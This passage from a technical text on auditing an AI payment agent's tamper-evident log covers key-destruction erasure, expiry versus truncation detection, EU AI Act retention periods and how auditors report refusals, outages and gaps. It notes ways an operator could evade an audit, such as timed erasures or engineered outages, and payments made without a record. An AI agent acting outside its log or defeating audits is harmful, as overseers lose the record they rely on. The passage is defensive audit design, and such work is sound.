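The recorder encrypts each payload, so the operator can erase the payload of entry 905 by destroying its key, provided that nobody can derive the key again. As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, deleting only that key achieves nothing, because the recorder can derive it again from the epoch key. The operator therefore has to destroy or replace the epoch key and, by the same reasoning, the master secret that produces it. Before doing so, the operator must encrypt the other 99 payloads in the epoch under new keys. Using an independent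 random key for each payload would avoid this work.

Expiry dates suit bulk deletion better. In the design by Eichner and colleagues, the ledger deletes its private key after a set time, which makes all the data encrypted under it unreadable. Encrypted intermediate results use the same key, so they become unreadable too. The ledger also deletes its record of who used the data. An agent's log should keep a record of the deletion, since an auditor will need to know why the data are gone.

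The table compares an erased payload, a truncated log, and a log whose oldest entries have expired.

| | Payload of entry 905 erased | Entries 940–960 removed | Entries 1–500 expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the host supplies | 960 records, 959 payloads | 939 records with their payloads | 460 records with their payloads, and h_500 |
| Recomputed head | h_960 | h_939 | h_960 |
| Comparison with the ledger | Matches | Fails | Matches |
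| What the audit can cover | Everything except the content of entry 905 | Nothing after entry 939 | Entries 501–960 |

In the last case, the operator supplies h_500. The enclave starts from that value, adds the remaining 460 entries and must arrive at the ledger's h_960. A false h_500 would give a different result. The auditor's earlier report covers entries 1 to 700, so the expired entries have already been audited.

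An operator could also erase the payload of entry 940 and claim that a data protection request required it. Unless the bank statement settles the matter, the answer for that entry should be "undecidable", as with a version pruned under REBOUND. The payload of entry 905 matters less to this query because its record shows an email, not a payment.

The recorder should log each erasure as a new entry with the erased payload's number, the reason, who approved it and when. An erasure shortly after the auditor announces the audit needs a particularly good explanation. Bindschaedler and colleagues present key destruction as a practical mechanism and do not claim that it satisfies EU data protection law. That depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy, and whether someone can still link the remaining details to a person.

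The EU's AI Act limits how early an operator may delete logs. Zhao and colleagues report that an amendment adopted in July 2026 set the dates when the Article 12 logging duty starts for high-risk systems. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Whether a payment agent counts as high-risk depends on its use.

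Articles 19 and 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, may provide otherwise.

If an operator keeps logs for only the six-month minimum, a yearly audit will find about half the year's entries gone. The auditor should therefore audit at least twice a year or agree on a longer retention period in the contract. The minimum also means that if last month's entries are missing from a high-risk system's log, the operator cannot attribute the gap to routine expiry.

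### How to report refusals, outages and gaps

Readers should not mistake an audit that produced no answer for one that found no violation. The Agent Flight Recorder's verifier returns "verified", "tampered" or "incomplete", but "incomplete" covers events with different causes. The auditor often cannot tell which cause applies, so Shiina and colleagues treat keeping the records available as part of the provider's responsibility. An auditor's report should describe what happened and give a cause only if there is evidence for it.

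| Event | What the report should contain | Verdict if no violation is found |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal:** the operator declines to start the enclave or supply the log | The registered c, the date of the request, what was missing, and the operator's reply | Undecidable, with the refusal as a separate finding |
| **Outage:** the ledger does not answer by the agreed deadline | The time of each attempt and the last head the auditor verified | Undecidable for entries after that head |
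| **Gap:** the ledger's head is number 960, but the host supplies 939 entries | The missing numbers, 940 to 960, and the ledger's signed receipt | Undecidable, with a record-keeping failure as a separate finding |
| **Erasure:** a record exists without its payload | The entry's number and the logged reason for the erasure | Undecidable if the missing content could change the answer |

None of these events prevents the auditor from reporting a proven violation. If the ledger is down but the host supplies a log that contains entry 940 with the recorder's signature, the auditor can report the prohibited transfer immediately.

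A gap leaves the strongest evidence, since the ledger's receipt proves that 960 entries existed. For a refusal, the auditor has only the correspondence and the date the register received c. An outage leaves the weakest evidence, especially if an independent company runs the ledger and the operator had no part in the failure.

An operator that wants to avoid an audit would therefore prefer an outage to a refusal. The contract can make outages less attractive by setting a deadline, such as three days, after which an outage on the operator's own systems counts as a refusal. If the independent ledger is down, the auditor can repeat the audit with a new nonce once the service returns. The recorder cannot append new heads in the meantime, so the agent should not make payments. If the bank statement shows payments during the outage, the agent made them without a record.
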